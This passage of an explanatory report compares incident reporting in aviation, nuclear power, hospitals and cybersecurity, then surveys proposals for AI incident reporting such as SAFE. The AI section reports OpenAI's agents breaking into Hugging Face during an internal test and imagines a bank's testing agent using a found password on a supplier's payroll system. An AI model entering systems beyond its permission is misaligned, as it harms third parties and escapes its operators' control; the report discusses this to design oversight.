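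If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out and the emergency pumps would have had to replace it. But debris might have clogged the sump from which the pumps draw water in a long emergency, and might have damaged some of the pumps themselves. The NRC's analysts estimated that all these faults together had added 6 in 1,000, or about 1 in 170, to the probability of core damage in the year before the plant shut down that February. This was six times the threshold for a significant precursor, which no later US event had crossed by the early 2020s. The NRC's benchmark for an acceptable plant is about 1 in 10,000 a year from all causes.

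The figure of 1 in 170 is uncertain because it depends heavily on how likely the lining was to burst, and engineers had little experience with a hole like this one. The NRC published its preliminary analysis in September 2004, too late to guide the immediate response. Risk models also account fairly well for pumps, valves and operators' slips, but not for management overlooking corrosion for years.

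Even so, the method helps to show whether lesser events could lead to severe ones, which raw counts of near misses cannot do. For each event, the analysts trace the sequence that would end in a severe one and estimate how much of it remained. This requires a detailed model of the plant and long records of how often its parts fail. Decades of compulsory reports have helped to supply those records.

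News reports more often mention the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which is instead meant to help officials quickly tell the public how serious an event was. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly wealthy countries, introduced it in 1990. It runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident, with level 0 for events of no safety significance. Three Mile Island was rated level 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima level 7.

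INES ratings reflect harm to people and the environment, damage inside the plant, and the loss of safety layers. An event that only weakened the safety layers can reach level 3 at most, no matter how close it came to disaster. The hole at Davis-Besse is usually listed at level 3. A rating can change as facts emerge. Japanese officials first rated Fukushima at level 4 in March 2011, then raised it to 5, and then to 7 a month after the accident. INES is useful for public communication, but an engineer deciding which near miss to study first would learn more from the precursor estimate.

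### The warning that did not reach Three Mile Island

Davis-Besse had also had a near miss 25 years before the discovery of the hole. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve opened to let off pressure and stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam. But the gauge the operators were watching showed the water level rising, because the falling pressure had let steam form elsewhere and push water towards the gauge. The operators concluded that the system had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they realised what was happening and closed a second valve to stop the leak. The reactor was at only 9% of full power, so it was producing little heat and the core was not damaged.

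Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that designed the reactor, saw that the incident could have been much worse. In February 1978 one of them, Bert Dunn, warned in a memo that the same mistake in a reactor at full power could uncover the core and damage the fuel. He wanted the company to tell its customers' operators not to cut back the pumps so soon. Colleagues worried that the new instruction might cause a different problem. They asked another manager about it but got no answer, and the company sent nothing out.

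The NRC knew about the Davis-Besse event because the plant had reported it. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, pressed his concerns about the plant for more than a year before taking them to two of the agency's commissioners on 22 March 1979.

Six days later the same kind of valve stuck open in Three Mile Island's second reactor, which Babcock & Wilcox had also designed. The operators misread the water level in the same way and cut back the emergency pumps. This time the reactor had been running at 97% power. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

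President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), found that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human error. It traced the operators' mistakes to poor training, confusing procedures and a failure to learn from earlier events, including the one at Davis-Besse. It also criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing new plants and having no systematic way to learn from the plants already running.

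As with TWA Flight 514, the people who most needed the warning never got it. Many pilots had stayed silent for fear of punishment, but Davis-Besse had reported its event, as required, and the NRC had investigated it. However, nobody had the job of working out what the event meant for other plants, telling those plants, and checking that they acted.

### Hostages of each other

The nuclear companies created INPO in 1979 to do that job, among others. The Kemeny Commission named it as a body that might run an industry programme of safety standards and independent evaluations. INPO's staff study event reports from member plants, pick out those relevant to other plants, and send every plant recommendations. When they next inspect a plant, they check whether it has followed the recommendations.

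INPO inspects each plant about every two years. Its teams include experienced staff on loan from other companies, who know from their own jobs what a well-run control room looks like. They watch people at work and look for problems that may not break any regulation, such as sloppy maintenance or managers who do not listen. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

INPO keeps the plants' grades confidential, but each year its president shares them with the heads of all the companies at a private meeting. The head of a company with a poor grade has to hear it in front of the people best able to understand what it means.

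The political scientist Joseph Rees studied how this worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to a belief that spread through the industry after Three Mile Island, that another serious accident at any plant could close them all. If the public turned against nuclear power, or the NRC shut down every reactor of the same type, even the best operator would suffer for the mistakes of the worst. Each company therefore had a selfish reason to care how the others ran their plants.

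The Price-Anderson Act creates part of this dependence. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance can pay, every other operator has to contribute, up to a limit that is now more than $150 million per reactor.

A common fate gives companies a reason to watch each other, but it does not make a stubborn company listen. Rees describes several other sources of pressure. Many of INPO's leaders came from the US Navy's nuclear programme and brought a shared idea of how to run a reactor. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine. The companies' mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The NRC's power to close a plant backs up all of these pressures.

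INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO's president wrote a scathing letter to the board of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, and the pressure soon forced out the company's two most senior executives. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on the NRC, although INPO could look into management in a way that the NRC could not.

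The companies also risked less by being candid than most businesses do. In the 1980s nearly all of them were regional monopolies, so a utility in Ohio could tell one in Georgia about a faulty pump without losing customers.

US plants improved greatly after INPO's founding. In 1980 the typical reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year, and by the late 1990s it did so less than once a year. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, since it set targets for this measure and compared plants on it. But the NRC also tightened its rules in the same period, operators gained experience, and companies had financial reasons to keep reactors running. As with ASRS, there was no comparable group of American plants outside the system.

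INPO's secrecy has also drawn criticism. INPO gave some of its event analyses to the NRC on condition that the agency kept them private, and a public interest group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued to see them. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled for the NRC, holding that the government may withhold commercial information that a company provides voluntarily and would not normally publish. The industry argued that plants would be less frank if outsiders could read the results. But without access, outsiders cannot judge whether INPO is strict. Companies that fear for their collective reputation have reason both to correct one another and to keep embarrassing facts within the group.

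### Reporting across borders

In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident, operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in response, much as US operators had founded INPO after Three Mile Island. Like INPO, WANO arranges peer reviews and the exchange of event reports between operators, but it has no single powerful regulator behind it. Operators may also feel less answerable to colleagues on another continent than to those they meet every year.

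Governments have their own channel, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the IAEA runs with the Nuclear Energy Agency. National authorities send it reports on events that hold lessons for other countries. Most reports stay within the participating organisations, although the two agencies publish periodic summaries. Countries choose which events to submit, so the number of reports from a country reflects its willingness to share as much as its safety.

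### When plants do not look, or do not tell the truth

The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse developed even though reporting was compulsory, NRC inspectors were based at the plant and INPO teams visited regularly. The leak had probably begun in the mid-1990s, but the hole wasn't discovered until March 2002. Within two weeks of the discovery, the NRC had asked every US operator of a pressurised water reactor, the type used at Davis-Besse, about the condition of its reactor lid.

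Staff had seen many signs. Deposits of boric acid built up on the lid, and workers did not remove all of them when the reactor was shut down for refuelling. A photograph from 2000 showed rust-coloured acid that had run down from the lid. Fine rust in the air clogged the filters of radiation monitors so quickly that staff eventually had to change them every other day. People treated each of these as a nuisance to clean up and did not look hard for a common cause.

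The 60-day deadline for a written report starts when a plant discovers an event, so reporting depends on inspections. A company that saves money by inspecting less will have less to report. The rules also offer little help when a fault resembles none of the listed triggers until it is far advanced. For example, the licence set no limit on how many times staff changed a filter.

In August 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in similar nozzles, the NRC asked operators about theirs. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect them by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, asked to wait until its planned refuelling in the spring, and made its past inspections sound more thorough than they had been. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down, but they agreed to let it run until 16 February. The NRC's inspector general found that they had allowed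 the delay largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary later acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and agreed to pay $28 million. Juries convicted two people who had worked at the plant. These penalties may deter others from lying, but they came years after the danger had passed. In 2001 the NRC had relied on the company's account of a lid that NRC inspectors had not examined.

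A second scandal broke in Japan in August 2002. The government announced that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the country's largest utility, appeared to have falsified inspection records at its nuclear plants in 29 cases since the late 1980s. Many of the cases involved cracks in the core shroud, a steel cylinder that surrounds the reactor's fuel. TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 all 17 of its reactors were shut down for checks.

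The truth came out through Kei Sugaoka, a contractor who had inspected the reactors for General Electric and who wrote to the Japanese authorities in 2000. They took two years to make the matter public, and in the meantime they gave TEPCO his name. An engineer at a Japanese utility who learned of this would have had good reason to keep quiet. People who report aviation incidents to NASA, by contrast, trust it because it has kept their identities from the FAA for half a century.

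Japanese rules also gave engineers a motive to falsify records. The rules set no standard for how large a crack a reactor could safely tolerate, and in effect required old equipment to meet the same standards as new. Recording a small crack could therefore keep a reactor out of service for an expensive repair that the engineer thought unnecessary. This suggests that people are more likely to hide a fault when reporting it automatically brings serious consequences, though it does not excuse the false records. In 2003, Japan introduced standards for judging cracks.

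In 2007, TEPCO also disclosed that in 1978 control rods had slipped out of place in a Fukushima Daiichi reactor that was supposed to be shut down, starting a nuclear reaction that lasted about seven and a half hours. Another utility, Hokuriku Electric, admitted that it had hidden a nearly identical event at its Shika plant in 1999. A report in 1978 might not have prevented the event at Shika, but TEPCO kept its own event secret for 29 years, so Hokuriku's staff and other operators of such reactors had no chance to learn from it.

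The Fukushima disaster of 2011 began with an earthquake and a tsunami. The cracks and false records did not cause it, but some people see a connection in Japan's weak oversight. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told CNN that the meltdown followed years of collusion between the government and TEPCO, including "self-inspections" that missed safety problems.

She was commenting on a proposal, in an internal document, to cut the NRC's annual inspection hours by 40%, which Nilsen reported in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (2026). Officials said the cuts would not affect the inspectors, typically two, stationed at each plant. One NRC staff member told Nilsen, "We have found stuff the plants did not find." US plants would still have to report the same events, but the NRC would have fewer chances to discover what they had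 missed or left out.

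## What happened when medicine and cybersecurity copied these systems?

Medicine copied aviation's reporting forms but not much of what made them useful. US hospitals still miss about half of the harm their care causes patients, and they investigate only some of what they catch. Cybersecurity tried to copy aviation's crash investigators instead. The US Cyber Safety Review Board published three reports before the government dismissed its members in January 2025. A law requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents has yet to take effect.

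### Hospitals borrow from aviation

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the US government, estimated in *To Err Is Human* that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. It pointed to aviation as a field that had done better. It proposed requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries to their state, and letting staff report lesser events voluntarily, with legal protection.

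The states built only part of the mandatory system. In 2008, 25 states and the District of Columbia had a mandatory system for reporting patient harm, and ten years later the number of states had risen to 26, according to *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). The report is by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which audits the department's programmes.

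Congress supplied the legal protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The Act lets a hospital send its incident reports, and its analysis of them, to a patient safety organisation, which pools material from many hospitals and sends back advice. A patient's lawyer generally cannot obtain this material or use it in court. The lawyer can still use the patient's medical record, so the Act does not stop anyone from suing over the event.

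This resembles the FAA's promise not to use ASRS reports. But unlike the FAA, the Act does not waive penalties, so a nurse gets no reward for reporting her own mistake.

### How much harm hospitals catch

Nobody knows what share of aviation events reach ASRS, but HHS OIG has measured the equivalent share for hospitals. It found harmful events in medical records, then asked the hospitals whether they knew about them.

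HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) examined a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Doctors read the records that reviewers had flagged as suggesting a problem and found 302 events in which care had harmed a patient, though not always through a mistake. The hospitals answered questions about 293 of these events, and their incident reporting systems had captured 40 of them, or 14%. Staff had reported only two of the 18 most serious events, in which patients died or suffered permanent disability.

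The true figure may have been somewhat higher. HHS OIG asked its questions about two years after the events, and some hospitals may have lost records or withheld them for fear of being sued.

HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. The table combines the report's figures with details from Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

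| | Patients discharged in 2008 | Patients discharged in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events with a reply from the hospital | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%), with another 16% unclear |
| What counted as capture | An entry in an incident reporting system | An entry in an incident reporting or other surveillance system |
| Investigated by the hospital | 28 of 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
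| Followed by a change | 5 | 11 |

The second study counted more ways of catching harm than the first, so the rise from 14% to between 35% and 51% is not a like-for-like comparison. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%. Hospitals may have become better at finding harm without their staff becoming any more willing to report it.

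Legal duties did not guarantee reports either. Of the 94 events that hospitals captured in the later study, federal or state rules required them to report 15 to an outside body, and they reported five. HHS OIG found that they had told the states about only one of eight reportable events. Two of the seven they left out contributed to patients' deaths. These are small numbers, but an earlier study by the same office had a similar result, with three reports for 35 reportable events.

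### Why staff leave harm unreported

The simplest explanation is that staff often do not know what to report. In the 2012 study, hospital administrators told HHS OIG that staff would not have seen 62% of all the events as reportable. Another 25% were of a kind staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Administrators at 34 hospitals said they wanted to hear about any harm, yet none of these hospitals had a list of events that staff must report.

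Staff reported every fall in the sample but only one of 17 catheter-related harms. A fall is sudden and obvious, whereas a catheter infection develops over days and may not be anyone's fault. Staff also tended to think the forms were for mistakes, so they did not fill one in when a patient suffered a known side effect. Four patients in the sample bled to death after taking blood thinners, and none of those deaths was entered in a reporting system.

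Pilots and reactor crews can recognize a reportable event more easily than hospital staff, because they can often check it against an assigned altitude or a written limit. In 2012, the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services suggested that the responsible agencies create a list of reportable events for hospitals, and they agreed. In 2025, the office was still asking them to agree on common definitions of harm, and its website lists that recommendation as open.

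But even clearly defined events may still go unreported if reporting them makes an organisation look worse. According to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* (2025), nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that seriously injured their Medicare residents and put them in hospital, though few events are easier to recognise. Medicare uses the homes' own reports to calculate the fall rates it publishes to help families choose a home, so a home that reports fewer falls looks safer. Hospitals have a similar incentive to underreport infections. Medicare can cut their payments if they do not report certain infections, but it also cuts payments to the hospitals with the worst results.

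*Most doctors have negative experiences of reporting incidents* (Stewart, Harrison and Lawton, 2013) says that doctors may also keep quiet because they expect punishment or doubt that reporting will help. HHS OIG's figures don't measure how common this is, because its explanations came from administrators rather than from the nurses and doctors who had stayed silent. Administrators are more likely to think of confusion or lack of time than of staff being afraid of them.

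The two studies also provide little evidence on whether the 2005 Act reduced that fear. The government published its main regulations under the Act in November 2008, a month after the first group of patients had gone home. By 2018 the protection was well established, but staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, so legal protection could not have persuaded them to report those events.

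### Copying the filing cabinets

Carl Macrae, a psychologist who has studied airline safety, thinks hospitals copied the wrong part of the system. Early advocates of patient safety liked to imagine an engineer finding a defective orange wire in one aircraft, and airlines everywhere then checking the same wire in theirs. This requires someone to work out why the wire failed, find out which other aircraft have it, and make sure people replace it. Airlines had spent decades building the organisations to do this before they added incident reporting, but hospitals had not, as Macrae (2015) points out in *The problem with incident reporting*.

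In 1989 British Airways had 47 four-drawer filing cabinets full of past investigations, most of which were only of historical interest. Macrae writes that healthcare "has simply reproduced the filing cabinets".

Macrae's main example is England's National Reporting and Learning System, which the National Health Service (NHS) set up in the early 2000s. Falls made up about a fifth of its 1.7 million incidents. Hospitals treated a rising number of reports as a sign of a good safety culture, whereas airline safety investigators worry about receiving too many. Macrae argues that many reports of the same event suggest that staff report well but the hospital learns badly. He would rather have fewer reports, concentrated on serious or surprising events.

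Macrae also criticises hospitals for having staff report incidents to their managers, who may punish them or fail to pass on bad news. Airline staff usually report to a separate safety team that answers directly to the board. He thinks hospitals waste effort on longer forms. If a patient receives someone else's medicine, that alone justifies an investigation, and further details on the form may turn out to be wrong.

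A writer on the Society of Hospital Medicine's blog estimated that handling these reports costs his own hospital $1.6 million a year and the whole country $2.4 billion, assuming that American hospitals file 30 million reports a year and that each takes 80 minutes of staff time. He thought the money might be well spent if the reports produced useful insights, but that they mostly did not.

Macrae's argument is persuasive, but he did not test it, and the American figures only partly support it. In the later study, 11 of the 17 investigations led to improvements, which suggests that hospitals would learn more if they investigated more. However, hospitals choose which events to investigate, and the others might have taught them less. In the earlier study, hospitals investigated most of the reported events and changed little. Perhaps the investigations were poor, or perhaps most of the events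 were isolated, as the hospitals believed. Better investigation could not have helped directly with the 16 grave events that nobody reported, although staff might report more if they saw that their reports led to changes.

Large collections of reports can also be useful in themselves. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to Macrae, came from researchers who had analysed more than 50,000 reports from general practices and other primary care in England and Wales. They agreed with him that the NHS should not simply aim for more reports, but they had found ways to learn from the ones it had. Macrae acknowledges some successes, such as a national warning in 2008 about hydrogen peroxide in the water supply for dialysis patients.

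In 2024 England finished replacing its old incident database with a new service, Learn from Patient Safety Events. Hospitals now have more freedom to choose which incidents to investigate in depth, so they can concentrate on those they can learn the most from. A national healthcare investigation branch, modelled partly on air accident investigation, opened in 2017. In 2023 it became an independent body with legal powers to obtain evidence, and in 2025 the government announced plans to move it into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals. Staff may become less candid if they come to see the investigators as part of the regulator. The FAA solved this problem by having NASA handle its reports.

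### A crash investigator for computer networks

Security experts had discussed a cyber version of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) for years before *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021) set out what it would need. The report came from a four-month online workshop with more than 70 experts, according to Shostack's *Lesson-learning workstream*.

*Learning from Cyber Incidents* identifies several ways in which hacking differs from a plane crash. Most cyber incidents leave nothing like a crash site, so a board first has to discover that something has happened. There are also far too many incidents to investigate each one, so a board needs clear rules for choosing among them. And when a security product fails to stop an attack it was sold to stop, people rarely investigate or report the failure.

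Experts at a workshop organised by Harvard's Belfer Center also considered a cyber version of ASRS. The Center noted that people had proposed near-miss reporting for cybersecurity but nobody had run even a trial. It saw two obstacles: the need to protect whistleblowers and companies' reluctance to reveal their weaknesses. Pilots had a union to negotiate for them, and most feared the FAA more than their employer, whereas a security engineer who reports a near miss may be revealing her employer's secrets.

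### The rise and fall of the Cyber Safety Review Board

In cybersecurity, the US government first copied aviation's accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). In May 2021 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to create the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022. The board took its name and purpose from the NTSB but lacked much of what makes the NTSB effective: full-time investigators, a basis in statute and the power to issue subpoenas. Its members were part-time volunteers from government and industry, and it existed only by executive order.

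The US Cyber Safety Review Board completed three reviews. The first, in 2022, concerned a flaw in Log4j, free software built into a huge number of other programs. The second, in 2023, was about Lapsus$, a loose group of young hackers who broke into large technology companies. The third, in 2024, examined how hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials.

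The Microsoft review was the board's best work. It concluded that the company could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul. Under the board's questioning, Microsoft also corrected its public account of how the hackers might have obtained the key. The board did this without a subpoena because Microsoft cooperated. Microsoft had good reason to, as a large supplier to the government, but another company might have refused. Outsiders also cannot tell what any company left out.

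Biden had ordered the board to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian spies entered government networks through a software update, but the board never reviewed that attack. In 2023, DHS asked Congress to give the board a legal basis and limited subpoena power, but Congress did not.

Critics also complained about conflicts of interest. Several members worked for technology and security companies, so they might have to judge a competitor or a customer. The deputy chair was a Google executive, and another member took her place for the Microsoft review. The NTSB also relies on industry experts. Under what *Learning from Cyber Incidents* calls its party system, it formally names organisations such as the aircraft's manufacturer as parties to the investigation. These parties help establish the facts, but NTSB staff write the analysis and its board members decide on the cause.

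On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, DHS removed the members of all its advisory committees, including the review board. In its memo, DHS referred to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The review board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking campaign that had penetrated at least nine telecommunications companies. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) lists the department's AI Safety and Security Board among the other committees affected.

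In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a computer scientist who had worked with two other DHS committees warned that the dismissed members' replacements would tell the department what it wanted to hear. DHS said the dismissed members could reapply. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and other lawmakers later asked DHS to bring the board back, Barnabi reported in *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*. DHS had not done so by late 2025, and it is unclear whether it has since.

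The board had no subpoena power, which may have limited what it learned, but its work ended because it lacked independence. A law could have made the board harder to dismiss, though not impossible. Trump also removed the NTSB's vice chair in 2025, but the NTSB kept its staff and powers and continued its investigations.

### A reporting law that has not taken effect

For most companies, reporting a cyber attack to the US government has been voluntary. After the SolarWinds hack and the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the East Coast, Congress decided that voluntary reporting was not enough. It passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, as SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) recounts. The duty to report begins only when the Cybersecurity and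 Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) finishes the detailed rule.

The CIRCIA rule that CISA proposed in 2024 would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including energy, healthcare and finance. They would have 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. An incident counts only if it "actually jeopardizes" a computer system or the information on it, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. A company that stops an attack just in time would have nothing to report, so the rule would collect few near misses.

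CIRCIA fixes some of the weaknesses of the earlier schemes. CISA can subpoena a company that does not report (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). If a company reports properly, regulators may not base an enforcement action solely on the report, and plaintiffs may not use it as evidence.

But CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the rule, then target dates in May and September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027, more than six years after the SolarWinds attack was discovered. By comparison, NASA began taking pilots' reports 16 months after the crash of TWA Flight 514, and the NRC tightened its reporting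 rules within about a year of Three Mile Island.

Part of the delay was political, because a DHS shutdown disrupted CISA's schedule. CISA also had a harder task than the FAA and the NRC, which each dealt with a single industry they already regulated. It has to write one rule for hospitals, banks and power companies, many of which already report to other agencies.

When the rule takes effect, CISA will receive a large number of reports about attacks on American companies. Unless DHS revives the review board or Congress creates a stronger one, no independent body will be responsible for investigating the worst attacks. Hospitals were in much the same position when Macrae wrote about the filing cabinets.

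## What do advocates want AI to copy?

Advocates want AI to copy the confidential reports that pilots send to NASA, the compulsory notices that nuclear plants send to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the independent investigations that follow plane crashes. They disagree mainly about whether reporting should be voluntary for AI companies. The most prominent voluntary scheme is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which a coalition including Nvidia proposed in August 2026. SAFE is modeled on the NASA system, but it would not shield companies from penalties or lawsuits. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had not joined the coalition by October.

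### Early proposals

In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned in *AI incident reporting* that the UK government had no reliable way to learn when AI systems failed. It proposed that the government start by reporting AI failures in its own public services, then look for gaps between existing regulators and build a team to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents. The US nuclear industry had no such team before the Three Mile Island accident, and a warning from one plant never reached another.

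In the United States, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed combining three reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, a voluntary channel would take incidents the law did not cover, and the public would have a simple channel. Government, industry and nonprofits would all use the same reporting standard. CSET, which published the brief, also wanted an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, much as the NTSB investigates crashes. The public channel is based less on aviation, because passengers seldom see what goes wrong in a cockpit, while people who use AI often see a failure before its developer does.

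The Federation of American Scientists proposed a hub, also in 2024, that was closer to ASRS. It would take voluntary, confidential reports of AI failures, accidents, security breaches and other hazards. A federal agency would run it, probably NIST, which sets technical standards but does not regulate AI companies. Like NASA, NIST could promise confidentiality and could not punish anyone. But pilots also report because the FAA usually waives their penalties. AI had no federal regulator that could offer the same, and companies had more to fear from courts, customers and the press.

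### Reporting whatever weakens the case for safety

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a compulsory system for the most extreme risks. It draws on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

A developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the model does not pose a serious threat, and it would rest on narrow claims that evidence can support or undermine. One claim might be that the model cannot help a programmer with no security training to find and exploit flaws in realistic software. Ortega defines an incident as any event that weakens one of these claims.

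Suppose a security firm discovers that such a programmer has used the model to break into a copy of a water company's network. Nobody's water supply is at risk, but the claim now looks doubtful. The developer would have to tell a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most.

This resembles a nuclear plant's licence in that the company commits itself before it has anything to hide. But a claim about what a model cannot do leaves more room for argument than a licence limit, which is usually a number, such as 72 hours to repair a generator. A developer could also word its claims so loosely that few events would weaken them.

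The agency in Ortega's plan would have more power than any single US aviation body. It could coordinate an emergency response, question the model at length, examine some of its internal workings and demand documents. It could then order every relevant developer to improve its safety measures. In aviation, the NTSB investigates and recommends, and the FAA decides what to require. Combining the two jobs would make the findings harder for companies to ignore but also give companies more reason to be guarded with investigators.

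Ortega's system would cover only publicly released models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so his rules might not have applied, though he notes that developers could, in principle, write similar cases for models they use internally.

### SAFE, an exchange run by industry

The Open Secure AI Alliance launched on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It began with about two dozen members and had more than 120 by 4 August, when it published the SAFE proposal, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Its members include Microsoft, Intel, Visa and BlackRock. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting of the proposal. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, runs the alliance.

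The draft covers security incidents involving AI agents. Members would report an agent that enters or exploits another organisation's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects it has no permission to do so. Some near misses would also count, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

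Suppose a bank that belongs to SAFE uses an agent to test the security of its own website. The agent finds a password, tries it on a supplier's payroll system and gets in. The bank's staff had told the agent that everything it could reach was a simulation. The bank would still have to report the event, because under the draft "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". It would keep the agent's instructions, the log of its actions, and a record of the permissions and passwords it used. It would then follow this timetable:

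- The bank tells the supplier as soon as possible.
- If the agent may have exposed customers' data, the bank tells those customers within 72 hours.
- It sends SAFE a confidential report within four business days.
- It publishes a preliminary factual report within 30 days, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent this.
- It gives an update on its repairs within 90 days.

The 72-hour deadline comes from Cybersecurity Dive, and Axios gives the others.

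SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them. They might also publish tests and detection rules that other companies could use directly, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). This could help warnings reach other companies, unlike in 1974, when United's warning did not reach TWA. INPO does similar work with event reports from nuclear plants, but it also inspects the plants to see whether they have followed its advice.

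Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, expects near misses to be the most valuable reports. He told Infosecurity Magazine, for its article *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, that nobody publishes cases where an agent probes a boundary and fails. For example, if the supplier had changed its password the day before, the bank's agent would have done no harm, but other companies using similar agents could still learn from the attempt.

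SAFE is still a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it as a current request for comments in September 2026. Julien Soriano, an Nvidia security executive, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". The companies that train some of the most capable models are missing from the alliance. When asked in October about OpenAI's absence, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, gave no specific reason but said the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of companies, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026).

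If SAFE had been running in July, Hugging Face might have reported the attack as a member. But OpenAI held the agents' logs, and as a non-member it would have had no duty to share them.

### How SAFE differs from ASRS

SAFE's sponsors describe ASRS in ways that do not quite fit it. The Linux Foundation presents it as a system for analysing flight accidents, but ASRS does not keep reports of accidents. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's system and compared an agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and monitors everything it does, to a flight recorder. ASRS analysts work mainly from what the reporter tells them, not from the flight recorders that crash investigators use.

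SAFE therefore combines the confidential reports of ASRS with the evidence of a crash investigation.

| | ASRS | SAFE (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individual pilots, flight attendants, controllers, mechanics and others | Member organisations |
| Is reporting compulsory? | No | Joining is voluntary, but members agree to report listed events |
| Who holds the reports | NASA, which cannot punish anyone | SAFE, under independent governance that no single company controls |
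| Government's role | The FAA pays for the system and receives reports without names | Agencies may attend as "non-controlling observers" |
| Events | Mostly unsafe situations and mistakes, not accidents | Harmful incidents and some near misses |
| Evidence | The reporter's own account | Instructions, logs, permissions and passwords |
| Secrecy | NASA removes names and destroys the original report | The first report is confidential, but the company may later publish its own account |
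| Legal protection | The FAA cannot use the report and usually waives penalties for honest mistakes | None |

The lack of legal protection matters especially because SAFE asks for so much evidence. A pilot gives NASA a page or two of recollections, whereas SAFE members would preserve a detailed record of what the agent did and what its operators allowed. TinyFish, a company in the AI agent business, points out in its commentary *flight recorders without immunity* that under the draft "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and that the records a company keeps for SAFE could become evidence against it in court. Axios also reports that SAFE has no formal safe harbour, and that the alliance is relying on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing threat information.

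Companies do share information, but mostly about outside attackers, whereas a SAFE report would often describe what the company's own agent did to someone else.

### Proposals to strengthen the law

GovAI would instead strengthen the compulsory rules that the EU and some US states already have. Its September 2026 brief makes seven recommendations:

1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
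3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
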